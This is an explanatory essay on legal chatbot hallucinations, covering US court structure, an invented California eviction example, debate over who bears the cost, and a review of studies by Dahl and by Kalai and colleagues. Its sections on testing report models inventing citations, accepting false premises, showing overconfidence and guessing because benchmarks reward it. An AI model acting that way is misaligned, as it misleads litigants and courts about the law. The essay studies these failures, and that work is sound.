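# Who bears the cost when legal AI is least reliable on the least-cited law

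## Courts, citations and the errors legal AI makes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer legal questions, draft court papers and suggest court decisions to rely on. Their users include lawyers and unrepresented litigants, who are people without a lawyer in a court case. US courts call them "pro se" litigants and English courts call them "litigants in person". Many of them use free-tier models, which companies offer without charge. Researchers have found that chatbots make more errors about obscure court decisions than about famous ones, and evictions, debt suits and custody disputes rarely produce famous decisions. Do these errors therefore harm people without lawyers most, or do they harm courts and opponents more? Is an unrepresented person still better off with flawed help than with none?

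### The court ladder

Each U.S. state runs its own courts, which handle most cases about crimes, contracts, injuries and family disputes. The federal government runs a separate system for cases about federal law and the Constitution, bankruptcies, and certain disputes that cross state lines. In both systems, a trial court hears the evidence and decides the case. The losing side can then appeal to a higher court, which decides whether the trial court applied the law correctly. The counts below come from *Comparing Federal and State Courts*, a teaching aid from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

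| | State courts | Federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Last appeal | 52 courts of last resort (in most states, the supreme court) | U.S. Supreme Court |
| First appeal | about 46 intermediate appeal courts | 13 courts of appeals |
| Trial | about 16,000 trial courts | 94 district courts |

Few cases reach the higher courts. The U.S. Supreme Court usually does not have to hear an appeal, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts*, and state courts have the final say on what state law means. A dispute over a California eviction statute will normally stay in California's courts.

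Many states also have two kinds of trial court. General-jurisdiction courts hear serious crimes and large claims, while limited-jurisdiction courts hear traffic tickets, minor crimes, small claims and, in many places, evictions. Limited-jurisdiction courts have names such as municipal court, justice court or district court. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a research body, estimates in its *Limited Jurisdiction Courts Resource Guide* that 70 to 75 percent of the 83.2 million cases filed in state trial courts in 2017 were limited-jurisdiction cases.

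State courts handle nearly all US litigation. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (2024) estimates that they took in about 66 million cases in 2022. More than half concerned traffic, and about 13 million concerned money or property. Landlord-tenant disputes alone made up 4.7 percent of the total, or roughly 3.1 million cases, about ten times the 303,563 civil cases that U.S. Courts counted in all the federal district courts in fiscal year 2025. The state figure is probably growing. Preliminary data in NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* show that contract filings, which include evictions and debt collection, rose from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025 in the states that reported. In eviction, debt collection, small claims and family cases, which are all routine in lower courts, at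 least one side often has no lawyer.

### Precedent and citation

American courts decide new cases partly by relying on precedents, which are earlier decisions that a court must follow, or may find persuasive, when the same legal point comes up again. A higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, while a ruling from another state is only persuasive. According to the Department of Justice, a published opinion by a panel of a federal court of appeals also binds later panels, which cannot overrule it but can suggest that the full court reconsider the issue.

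A lawyer who argues that an agency owed a client a hearing will cite a case such as *Mathews v. Eldridge*, 424 U.S. 319 (1976), a leading Supreme Court decision on fair procedure. The citation names the two parties and gives the decision's location, volume 424 of the *U.S. Reports*, page 319. Each level of federal court has its own series of volumes, called a reporter. Supreme Court opinions appear in the *U.S. Reports*, courts of appeals opinions in the *Federal Reporter*, and district court opinions in the *Federal Supplement*. A judge or an opponent can use the citation to find the case and check whether it supports the argument.

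A decision may be cited thousands of times or never. The least-cited law consists of decisions and rules that later courts and other texts seldom mention, so they seldom appear in an AI model's training data.

### Why routine law leaves little text

A decision can become a precedent only if someone writes it down, and judges in routine cases mostly do not. State trial courts generally do not publish their decisions, and appeal courts do not publish all of theirs, according to *Case Law and Citators*, an Emory University law library guide. In Pennsylvania, typical trial-level decisions are available only from the court itself, according to Jenkins Law Library. In California, lawyers may not cite a state trial court's order at all, even as a persuasive example, according to GMSR, an appellate law firm.

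Appeals would fill the gap if there were more of them. In *Lawyerless Law Development*, Shanahan, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) divided the number of published appeal decisions in domestic violence cases by the number of cases filed, using data from three states over three decades. The rate was zero in most years and 0.1 percent in the highest year. They have no comparable figures for housing or debt, but they also expect low rates of appeal there, since people without lawyers rarely have the money or procedural skill to appeal.

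Judges in these courts have to improvise. One told Shanahan and colleagues that the ethics rules had been no help and described using a "smell test" instead. Others compared notes with colleagues or asked the clerk what other judges did. In one jurisdiction, judges wrote up their own solutions in an internal online resource. Litigants see none of this, and it is also missing from the public text used to train a model. Such a model can draw on the statutes, official forms, self-help guides and a small number of appeal decisions.

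### How a chatbot answers

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which produces text by prediction. In training, the developer runs an enormous body of writing through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the words that follow in that writing. When a user asks a question, the model calculates probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It does not look anything up, which is what people mean when they say that a chatbot answers "from memory".

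Legal citations are hard for a language model to get right. Their shared format appears constantly in training data, but the link between a particular pair of parties and a particular page number may appear only a few times or never. The model can still produce a believable volume and page number. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested 2023 models working from memory, generally set to return the most probable answer. Errors were still common, so random choice between likely words is not the main cause. In *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a plain-language summary from Stanford HAI, the same researchers suggest that models do better on prominent cases because other texts cite and discuss those cases more.

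With retrieval, the software first searches the web or a legal database, then gives the model the user's question and the passages it found, and the model writes its answer from those passages. Current chatbots can do this, but not for every question they do. Retrieval should help most with obscure law, where the model's memory is weakest. But Dahl and colleagues point out that the result depends on the quality of the search, vague questions are hard to search for, databases need constant updating, and the documents may contradict each other.

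An outdated source can make an answer wrong. On January 1, 2025, California increased the time a tenant has to respond to an eviction suit from 5 court days to 10. Staff at the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, had proposed a vote between regular meetings so that the official summons would not misstate the law (*Unlawful Detainer*, 2024). A saved copy of a California Courts self-help page still gives the limit as 5 days, so a chatbot that retrieved it could quote an official source word for word and give the wrong deadline.

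### Two meanings of "lower court"

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of federal court and found that errors became more frequent with each step down from the Supreme Court. The lowest courts in their study were the federal district courts, which is what most discussion of the result means by "lower court". But for most unrepresented litigants, the lower court is a county, housing or small claims court.

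The difference affects how widely the finding applies. Every district court decision in the sample had appeared in the *Federal Supplement*, so a model could have trained on it. A county judge's ruling in an eviction case usually produces no published opinion. A reasonable guess is that models do even worse on such rulings. However, much of what a tenant or debtor needs is in statutes, forms and official guides, which anyone can read online and which the study did not test.

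### Three kinds of error

A legal hallucination is a false statement about the law by an AI model, whether the model invented something or misdescribed something real. Hallucinations reach court in three main forms.

An invented citation refers to a decision that does not exist, or joins the name of one case to the reference number of another. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a Manhattan lawyer filed a brief full of invented citations that ChatGPT had generated. A judge who finds one can impose a sanction, such as a fine, an order to pay the opponent's legal fees, or dismissal of the case.

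Misstated law is harder to spot than an invented citation, because the case or statute is real but does not say what the chatbot claims. Looking up the citation only confirms that the source exists. Somebody has to read and understand it to find the mistake.

Legal AI can also get procedure wrong by giving the wrong deadline, form, fee or court. An answer can get all the substantive law right, mention no cases, and still contain one of these errors.

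### An invented example: a tenant in California

The tenant in this example, Ana, is invented, as are the chatbot's replies. The rules come from Tulare County Superior Court's *Unlawful Detainer (Eviction)* (2026), a packet for tenants responding to an eviction suit.

Ana's ceiling leaks and she is behind on the rent. Her landlord gives her a three-day eviction notice, but she stays. The landlord sues, and on Monday, June 1, 2026, someone hands her the summons and complaint. That evening she asks a free chatbot what to do. The correct reply is that she must file an answer, on form UD-105, within 10 court days. Weekends and court holidays do not count, so her last day is Monday, June 15. She must also pay a filing fee, which California Courts has put at $240 to $450, or ask for a waiver.

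The chatbot's reply gives Ana 20 days to answer, which is the limit when the server leaves the papers with another adult and then mails a copy, not the limit in her situation. She could catch the mistake that same evening, because the 10-day limit is on the summons. Staff at the court's self-help center, which offers free information, forms and help to people without lawyers, could also catch it if she contacts them in time. They can explain a deadline but cannot give legal advice or represent her. The landlord's lawyer will know on June 16 that no answer has arrived, and has no reason to warn her. The landlord can then ask for a default judgment, a win without a hearing. Ana may first learn of her mistake from the sheriff's lock-out notice, about a week before she loses her home. She can still ask the court to set the judgment aside, but only up to two days before the lock-out. If the chatbot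 had given her the outdated 5-day limit instead, she would have hurried and probably lost nothing.

Suppose Ana does read the summons and prepares her answer on time. The form lists more than a dozen possible defenses (CalMatters, 2024), and one covers a landlord's failure to keep the home habitable. The court's instructions ask her to explain why a defense applies, but not to cite case law. She still asks the chatbot which case bars a landlord from evicting a tenant whose ceiling leaks. Her question assumes a rule far broader than the real one. Dahl and colleagues found that the models they tested often accepted false premises, and Ana's chatbot does too. It names a real appeal decision about uninhabitable housing and describes it as a ban on such evictions. She finds the case online, which reassures her. The landlord's lawyer may notice the overstatement when reading her answer, or the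 judge may notice it at trial, which the court will set within 20 days of a request. Or nobody may mention it, and the judge may reject the argument in a sentence without writing an opinion. Ana would then never learn that she should have spent the time gathering photographs and repair requests.

The same reply cites *Delgado v. Harbor Terrace Apartments*, with a volume and page number, but the case does not exist and the citation leads to an unrelated dispute. Ana could find this out by looking up the case before she files. If she doesn't, the landlord's lawyer can find it within days of receiving her answer, at the landlord's expense, and the judge's staff can find it before trial, at the public's. Ana then risks a sanction and the loss of some credibility. This is the easiest of the three mistakes to prove, and it stays in the court file, where anyone can count it. If Ana instead missed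 her deadline because she relied on the 20-day figure, the file would show only a default judgment, as it does for a tenant who never tried to respond.

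## Three views of who bears the cost

Ana's missed deadline would mostly hurt Ana, while the invented citation would mostly hurt the landlord and the court. People who write about AI in the courts tend to emphasize one of these harms. Some expect unrepresented people to be hurt the most. Others accept that chatbots make mistakes but think flawed help is better than no help, which is the usual alternative. A third group, mostly judges and defense lawyers, thinks the harm falls on courts and opponents.

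### Unrepresented people pay

Dahl and colleagues conclude that general-purpose chatbots are riskiest for the people who would benefit from them most. They point to litigants who file in lower courts or less prominent jurisdictions, need complex legal information, ask questions based on a mistake, or don't know how far to trust the answer. A tenant without a lawyer could easily fit all these descriptions. The researchers think that teaching people to use chatbots more carefully might help with mistaken questions and misplaced trust, but it cannot fill gaps in a model's coverage of local law. Daniel Ho, a member of the team, told Marketplace in *AI can’t handle the truth when it comes to the law* (2024) that hallucination seems "most acute precisely if you have the least knowledge of the law".

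A lawyer's training helps even before the chatbot answers. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that the standard tests of legal AI use questions in which somebody with legal training has already put the facts in order, removed irrelevant details and stated what stage the case has reached. Unrepresented people have nobody to do this for them, so they may bury the important fact in the middle of a long story, or leave it out because they don't know it matters. Ana's deadline, for example, depends on how she received the court papers. If she doesn't mention that, a worse chatbot will give her a date based on an assumption instead of asking her, as a good one would.

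Lou and Shin also doubt that better models will fix the problem. Lawyers can supply the clear questions that a stronger model needs, so they may gain more from each improvement than other users. Lou and Shin cite research in which training models to reason made them, on average, 24 percent worse at declining to answer when they lacked the information. That research did not test legal advice, so it shows how the gap could widen but not that it has. Their other point, which does not depend on this research, is that the people whose questions are most likely to produce errors are also the least equipped to notice them.

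A subcommittee advising Colorado's courts raised a similar concern in the Legal Technology Advisory Committee's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a working list of topics rather than adopted policy. Its members wrote that confident errors could leave litigants "worse off than if they had filed nothing at all". A person who can't detect such an error probably can't fix it either. The members also feared that a polished answer would persuade some people to skip human help they urgently need.

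The University of Sussex describes a British housing dispute in which a woman had relied on advice from AI. Some of the advice was incomplete, some was slightly but significantly wrong, and some had raised her hopes too high. Only one of her nine claims, the one for her deposit, was feasible. Her advisers caught the problem, but many people in her position have no adviser.

### Simshaw's two-tier systems

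Law professor Drew Simshaw, in *Access to A.I. Justice* (2022), describes three ways AI could leave the legal system with one level of service for the rich and another for everyone else.

One view is that human lawyers remain better than AI but only some people can afford them, so everyone else makes do with cheap software. At best this software is better than nothing, and at worst it does harm that its users lack the legal and technical knowledge to notice. Even when its information is correct, it does not advocate for a client or answer to a disciplinary body, as a lawyer does. If the public comes to believe that software is good enough for poor people, support for legal aid could also fall, and some people who would have had a lawyer will get an app instead.

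Another version assumes the opposite, that AI makes lawyers much better. Large firms have the money, staff and connections to use it well, while small firms and legal aid offices fall behind. In the last version, AI changes little, and people who can't afford a lawyer today still can't. Simshaw thinks none of these outcomes is inevitable and that parts of all three could come true together.

Simshaw (2025), in *Interoperable Legal AI for Access to Justice*, sees signs of a divide between large firms and everyone else. Companies design and market the most powerful legal AI products for large corporate firms. Observers have contrasted a glitzy conference for those firms' suppliers with a modest one about technology for people who can't afford lawyers. Simshaw proposes more AI for poor people, with courts leading an effort to make forms, filing systems and AI tools work the same way across jurisdictions.

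Law360's *AI Legal Tools Could Be Too Pricey For Those Most In Need* covers a report in which the New York State Bar Association warned that landlords will probably be able to use AI to bring more cases against tenants, who may lack similar tools for their replies. Slaw's *A Digital Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing* (2024) makes much the same argument about Canada, where lawyers already had far better digital resources than people representing themselves.

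These arguments are about unequal gains, so they would hold even if chatbots made no errors. A tenant could get accurate answers from a free chatbot and still end up at a greater disadvantage against a landlord whose software files hundreds of evictions. Evidence that AI helps unrepresented people would not by itself rebut Simshaw's argument.

### Flawed help is better than none

The second view is that a chatbot should be compared with what the same person would have done without it, which may be nothing, rather than with a competent lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid across the United States, has found that the organizations it supports turn away at least half of the requests they receive. In Boston the share is over 60 percent, according to Glover (2025), in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*. The people turned away have to manage alone, and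 most Americans with a civil legal problem never ask a lawyer.

In Thomson Reuters' *Scaling Justice*, Demetrios Karis, who teaches design at Bentley University, compares keeping AI from unrepresented people to withholding a life-saving medicine because it may have side effects. Karis argues that AI tools can already help people avoid eviction or keep custody of their children, and that "doing nothing is not a neutral choice." Katherine Alteneder, former director of the Self-Represented Litigation Network, adds that people are using chatbots whether or not courts approve.

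Sateesh Nori, who worked in legal aid, came to the same position. According to LawNext's *Can AI Bridge the Justice Gap?* (2025), he spent two decades as a housing lawyer in New York City and helped launch Roxanne, an AI tool that explains repair rights to tenants. When he was interviewed for *Pioneers and Pathfinders* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Seyfarth, he had become chief legal futurist at LawDroid, a legal technology company. He said that legal aid lacks the people, money and tools to help everyone who needs it, and that AI has made technology cheaper, faster and better than ever.

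Nori's employer and Thomson Reuters both sell legal technology, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Several judges, who have no such interest, have also seen improvements. Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge of a federal trial court in New York, has noticed "better pleadings" from people without lawyers and some better-informed replies to requests to dismiss a case. But one brief Scanlon read seemed to make a lot of sense until it turned out to cite cases that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026).

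Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*, heard similar accounts from two Canadian judges. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Superior Court of Quebec, said many filings had become clearer and better organized, which helps judges as well as litigants. Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice said "the format gap has closed." But Hinkley did not think people understood their cases any better. They had also become harder to talk out of bad arguments, perhaps because their chatbots had told them the arguments were good.

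Better form can still matter a great deal. Clear structure and the right legal language often keep a court from dismissing a complaint at once, according to *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* by Colbert, who saw many such filings while working at a defense firm in Minneapolis. In an eviction, filing an answer on time may matter more than its quality, since even one that cites an invented case normally prevents a default judgment.

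Pathak (2026) describes a California tenant who overturned her eviction with ChatGPT's help. She faced $55,000 in back rent and penalties and could not keep her lawyer from a local tenant network. ChatGPT identified procedural errors in the trial judge's rulings, suggested what to do next and drafted her court papers, and she won several months later. Her case shows that such a result is possible, but we can't tell from it how often other tenants achieve one.

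Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, questions the claim behind such stories. She told Bloomberg Government that technology companies present their products as opening the courts to everyone, but that this depends on whether the products are good enough yet. People who hold the second view answer that the products are good enough for many tasks and getting better. They also object to rules aimed at the technology itself. In *The tool isn't the problem*, Butler (2026) argues that courts should judge a filing on its merits, however the litigant produced it. Despite its warnings, the Colorado subcommittee also opposed restricting access to AI, arguing that restrictions would tend to protect courts at the expense of the litigants they serve.

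### Courts and opponents pay

AI has made legal documents much easier to write, but someone still has to read them. Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal addressed this imbalance in an October 2026 ruling involving a man who had represented himself and relied on AI. "Judges are a limited human resource," Griffin wrote, and they cannot give unlimited attention to irrelevant material or always explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, notes that Griffin did not identify any specific AI error. She objected mainly to long lists of irrelevant citations and verbose, sometimes incomprehensible arguments, which would take up a judge's time even if every cited case were real.

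Checking citations adds more work. Hinkley used to read a brief, follow the argument and recognize the materials it relied on, but now he also has to ask whether the cited cases exist and support the argument. Reading submissions "used to be one job," he told Mach. "Now it's two." Paquette worries most about people whom a court has already restricted for repeatedly filing meritless suits. With AI, she said, they can waste ten times as much of the system's time. According to TechSpot, a federal judge in Minnesota became so frustrated with one litigant that he ordered any further filings "shredded without any additional notice."

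Opponents have to read these documents too. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, interviewed two lawyers who defend companies. Kristin White of Fisher Phillips estimated that an employment case against someone without a lawyer can cost 10 to 15 percent more to defend than a typical one. These litigants demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence. Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw described opponents who replied to her filings within an hour. An opposing lawyer would normally drop a weak motion because it costs too much to write, but someone with a chatbot has little reason to drop it.

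Colbert explains that defense lawyers can't ignore a bad filing because their client may lose the right to contest any claim they leave unanswered. They also have to check every citation, including the outdated and irrelevant ones. The most expensive filings look professional enough to need a full response but contain so many flaws that the response takes a long time to write.

Most of this evidence is impressionistic, as Paquette said of her own court's observations, because judges usually can't confirm that a litigant used AI. White and Vu represent employers and businesses and were describing their own caseloads. Higher defense costs are not always a waste. If a chatbot helps a worker file a good claim they would once have given up on, the employer will pay more because the worker has gained access to the court.

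The kind of case matters as well. The defense lawyers were mostly describing people who sue companies, often in federal court. Researchers have reported a steep rise in federal suits filed without a lawyer since ChatGPT became popular, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. In eviction and debt cases, the person without a lawyer is usually the one being sued. A chatbot may help that person contest a case they would otherwise have lost by default. This also makes work for the court and the landlord, but the legal system is supposed to do that work.

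### The first view in four premises

The case for the first view rests on four premises, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Premise | Who disputes it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes more errors as law becomes less cited. | Some holders of the second view, who expect better models and retrieval to close the gap | Current models are about as accurate on obscure decisions as on famous ones. |
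| Routine lower-court matters turn on the least-cited law. | Holders of the second view who think people mainly need help with forms and procedure | Most of these cases turn on statutes, deadlines, forms and facts, and AI handles those well. |
| Unrepresented people use weaker tools and cannot check the answers. | The second view, in part | Free-tier models match the tools that lawyers use, and ordinary users catch most errors. |
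| The errors leave these people worse off than having no AI. | The second view directly; the third view as an account of where most of the cost falls | Similar people get better results with AI than without it. |

The premise about routine cases needs more support than its proponents usually give it, because much of what a tenant needs is not case law. But the first view could still hold if the premise were revised. A county's filing fees or a local court's rules may also appear rarely in training data, and a mistake about them can do as much damage as one about a precedent.

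The premise about tools and checking makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. Many people without lawyers rely on general-purpose chatbots, according to NCSC's *AI tools, self-represented litigants & the future of access to justice*. If free-tier models became as good as the products that law firms buy, these users would still need some way to recognize a wrong answer. Good tools and legal training don't guarantee careful checking, either. Lou and Shin note that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026. The third view depends on litigants failing to check, because judges and opponents would have much less to do if litigants caught their own errors.

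The last premise is the most important and the hardest to test. Even if the others are all true, unrepresented people could still be better off with a chatbot that is often wrong if it gets them to court on time. Without AI, one tenant would have ignored the summons, while another would have gone to the court's self-help center or found a legal aid lawyer, so the same chatbot could help one and harm the other. Researchers would need to compare similar people with and without AI, ideally by assigning access at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot may be more determined or more comfortable with paperwork. The cases of the woman with nine claims and the tenant who overturned her eviction don't provide that comparison.

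The third view could be right even if all four premises are true, because the harm to litigants might be real but smaller than the burden on everyone else. The view would be less plausible if evidence showed that checking takes little time, or that judges save as much time on clearer filings as they lose on longer ones.

### How the views fit together

The total harm is not fixed, so one person's loss does not have to be another's gain. Colbert says that low-income litigants bear the risk of legal error, courts bear the administrative burden, and defense firms pay more for litigation. A single invented citation can cause all three. Who is harmed most also depends on the error. A wrong deadline mostly hurts the person who relied on it, while forty pages of irrelevant argument mostly burden the people who have to read them.

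The first two views can also both be right. AI might help most unrepresented people a little and harm a few badly. The average result would then support the second view, and the worst results would support the first. AI might also help every unrepresented person but help landlords and debt collectors more, as Simshaw fears.

The burden on courts can also affect people without lawyers. Griffin described judges' limited time as an access-to-justice problem, since a judge who spends a day on one litigant's irrelevant filings has less time for everyone else. A Vancouver lawyer told Mach that the city already has too few judges to hear each day's applications, and AI could add to the delays. The people waiting will include some who have no lawyer and some who have never used a chatbot.

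## Do errors rise as cases become less cited?

The view that AI's errors harm unrepresented people most assumes that AI makes more errors on less-cited law. Statistical theory gives a good reason to expect this, and tests of 2023 models found far fewer errors on the most famous Supreme Court decisions than on the rest. Those tests give weaker support to the common claim that errors keep rising at each lower level of court. A later experiment on free ChatGPT models counted invented citations but did not measure whether they became more common as the law became more obscure.

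### Why rare facts produce errors

From enough examples, a language model can learn rules, such as how to spell English words, and apply them in sentences nobody has written before. But no rule connects the names of the parties in a case to the page where the decision begins, so a model that didn't see that fact in training can only guess. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts "arbitrary" and work out how often a model should be expected to get them wrong.

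The analysis uses a statistical method, which goes back to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone reads ten mentions of court decisions. Four refer to case A, three refer to case B, and cases C, D and E get one mention each. Three of the ten mentions refer to cases that appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next mention will refer to a case not yet seen is 30 percent. A sample with many cases that appear only once has probably missed many others.

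In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. If 30 percent of the mentions in that data are of cases that appear only once, about 30 percent of the mentions in similar text should be of cases missing from the data. A model that imitates the data well will mention missing cases at about the same rate. Since it has no information about them, it makes up the details, and close to 30 percent of its statements will be false, even if every statement in the training data is true.

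The argument assumes the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because it rewards accurate probabilities.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It starts with an easier task, telling valid answers from invalid ones. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can use the model for this task by accepting the answers it gives a high probability and rejecting the rest. A model that sorts answers badly will also write bad ones, and its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting.

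For arbitrary facts, this leads to a lower limit on errors, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ S − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and S is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the data. W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

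Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then S is 0.20, and W is 364 because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero and at least 18 percent of its answers will be wrong. With only 1,000 statements, the square-root term would exceed 2 and the formula would give no useful minimum error rate, so the result is informative only for very large collections of text.

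Models are less likely to get a fact wrong when it appears many times in their training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears repeatedly in the training data.

It is unclear which of these groups court decisions belong to. Kalai and Vempala think that references to books and articles usually appear more than once, since even a paper that nobody cites is listed on its author's CV and in several indexes, so their theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest that the cause may instead be limited capacity, because a model must fit many other kinds of information into the same set of numbers.

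The same reasoning applies to a landmark such as *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which appears in many texts. An uncited district court ruling fits the theorem better, because people don't list it on CVs and developers try to remove duplicate copies from training data. But neither paper estimates how many court decisions appear only once, so we can't use the formula to calculate an error rate for case law.

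The theory also predicts different error rates for different parts of a routine case. A California tenant's deadline for answering an eviction suit appears in the statute, on the summons and in many guides. A county's fee for a particular form may appear on a single web page. Other things being equal, a model working from memory should do better on the deadline than on the fee. But when a deadline changes, as California's did in 2025, the old number may still appear more often than the new one.

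### When a model can decline or search

Dahl and colleagues cite Kalai and Vempala as showing that language models must sometimes hallucinate. But Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining. A model could answer a fixed list of questions correctly, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make an error.

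After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models work against this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a model that guesses will score higher than one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, just as a student does better by guessing on a multiple-choice exam than by leaving blanks.

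OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The newer model declined to answer 52 percent, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. The older model declined 1 percent, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A ranking by right answers would put the older model slightly ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors. If a chatbot tells a tenant like Ana that it doesn't know her deadline, she has a reason to read the summons or call the court's self-help center, which she wouldn't have if it guessed confidently.

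Developers could instead use tests that penalize wrong answers, and tell the model about the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. At exactly 75 percent, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.75 points.

Kalai and colleagues tried equivalent scoring on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The researchers also tried a simple remedy: the model answers twice and declines if its answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both wrong and right answers in all four models, so a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason not to use it. The questions were not about law, but a model should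 often decline questions about obscure law.

With retrieval, a model can answer correctly even if the fact was not in its training data. Kalai and Vempala think their analysis supports looking facts up in a database while answering. But retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing useful, the model can still make something up instead of saying so, and Kalai and colleagues say their analysis of errors also covers models that search.

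### How Dahl and colleagues tested case law

Dahl and colleagues tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Companies have since replaced all four, so the error rates are out of date. The study is still the main evidence for the premise because it shows how errors varied across kinds of cases.

The researchers drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts, spread evenly across years and, below the Supreme Court, across places. They ran more than 800,000 queries using 14 kinds of question, or tasks.

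| Difficulty | What the researchers asked about a case | How they found errors |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Whether it exists, which court decided it, its citation, who wrote the opinion | Compared answers with existing records |
| Moderate | Whether the court affirmed or reversed, a quotation, a case that it cites, the year a later case overruled it | Compared answers with existing records |
| High | Whether it agrees with another case | Compared answers with existing records |
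| High | Its facts, procedural stage, later history, core legal question and central holding | Looked for contradictions between two answers |

The last group of questions had no ready answer key, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its answers, and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. This check would miss cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice, so the true error rates may be higher than the reported ones.

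On the nine tasks with an answer key, error rates ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. These rates don't measure an ordinary user's chance of getting a wrong answer, because few people ask who wrote a randomly chosen opinion from the 1850s. But the models also did badly on questions that matter in a real dispute. GPT-4 was wrong about whether the court had affirmed or reversed in 45 percent of Supreme Court cases and 50 percent of appeals court cases, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. It contradicted itself 60 percent of the time when asked for the central holding of a Supreme Court case, which is the legal rule the case stands for.

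Some errors suggest that the models filled gaps with common answers. When the researchers asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, each model named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favored Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century justice, and PaLM 2 favored John McLean.

The researchers also asked the models about dissenting opinions that did not exist. GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69 percent of Supreme Court cases and 84 percent of appeals court cases. Llama 2 almost never did, but often because it wrongly denied that the case or the justice existed.

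A model could avoid many of these errors if it were less confident about the answers it gets wrong. Dahl and colleagues estimated confidence by asking a question ten times and counting how often the answers agreed, then compared this with how often the model was right. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence was a less reliable guide to them than that of PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5. All four models were overconfident, and the gap was generally wider for lower courts.

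### Do errors rise with each step down?

Errors rise from the Supreme Court down to the district courts when all the tasks with an answer key are combined, but the rise depends heavily on one of those tasks.

That task was to name the court that decided a case. The question included the case's citation, and the reporter's name in it reveals the level of the court. That leaves one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals court case and 94 for a district court case, so Dahl and colleagues expected the task to become harder at lower levels. GPT-4's error rate was 0 percent for the Supreme Court, 49 percent for the courts of appeals and 83 percent for the district courts. A model equally familiar with every case would probably still make more errors at lower levels if it sometimes had to guess.

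Five other tasks with an answer key covered all three levels. Each task was to say whether a case exists, or to give its citation, its author, a quotation from it or a case it cites. The table gives the simple average of the published error rates on these tasks, for prompts that included a few worked examples.

| Model | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 63% | 58% |
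| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 78% | 77% |
| PaLM 2 | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Without the court-naming task, GPT-4 makes fewer errors at each step down from the Supreme Court to the courts of appeals to the district courts. The other three models do better on Supreme Court cases than on courts of appeals cases, and about the same on courts of appeals and district court cases.

These averages have their own problems. Every case in the existence task was real, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes", and the models tended to do so. The researchers also counted a refusal to answer as no error. When GPT-4 was asked for a quotation without first seeing worked examples, its error rate was 31 percent for Supreme Court cases but 0.1 percent for cases from each of the lower levels. It probably declined to answer about most of the lower-court cases, since it is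 unlikely that it could quote thousands of obscure decisions word for word. With worked examples in the prompt, its error rate rose to 64 percent for the courts of appeals and 74 percent for the district courts.

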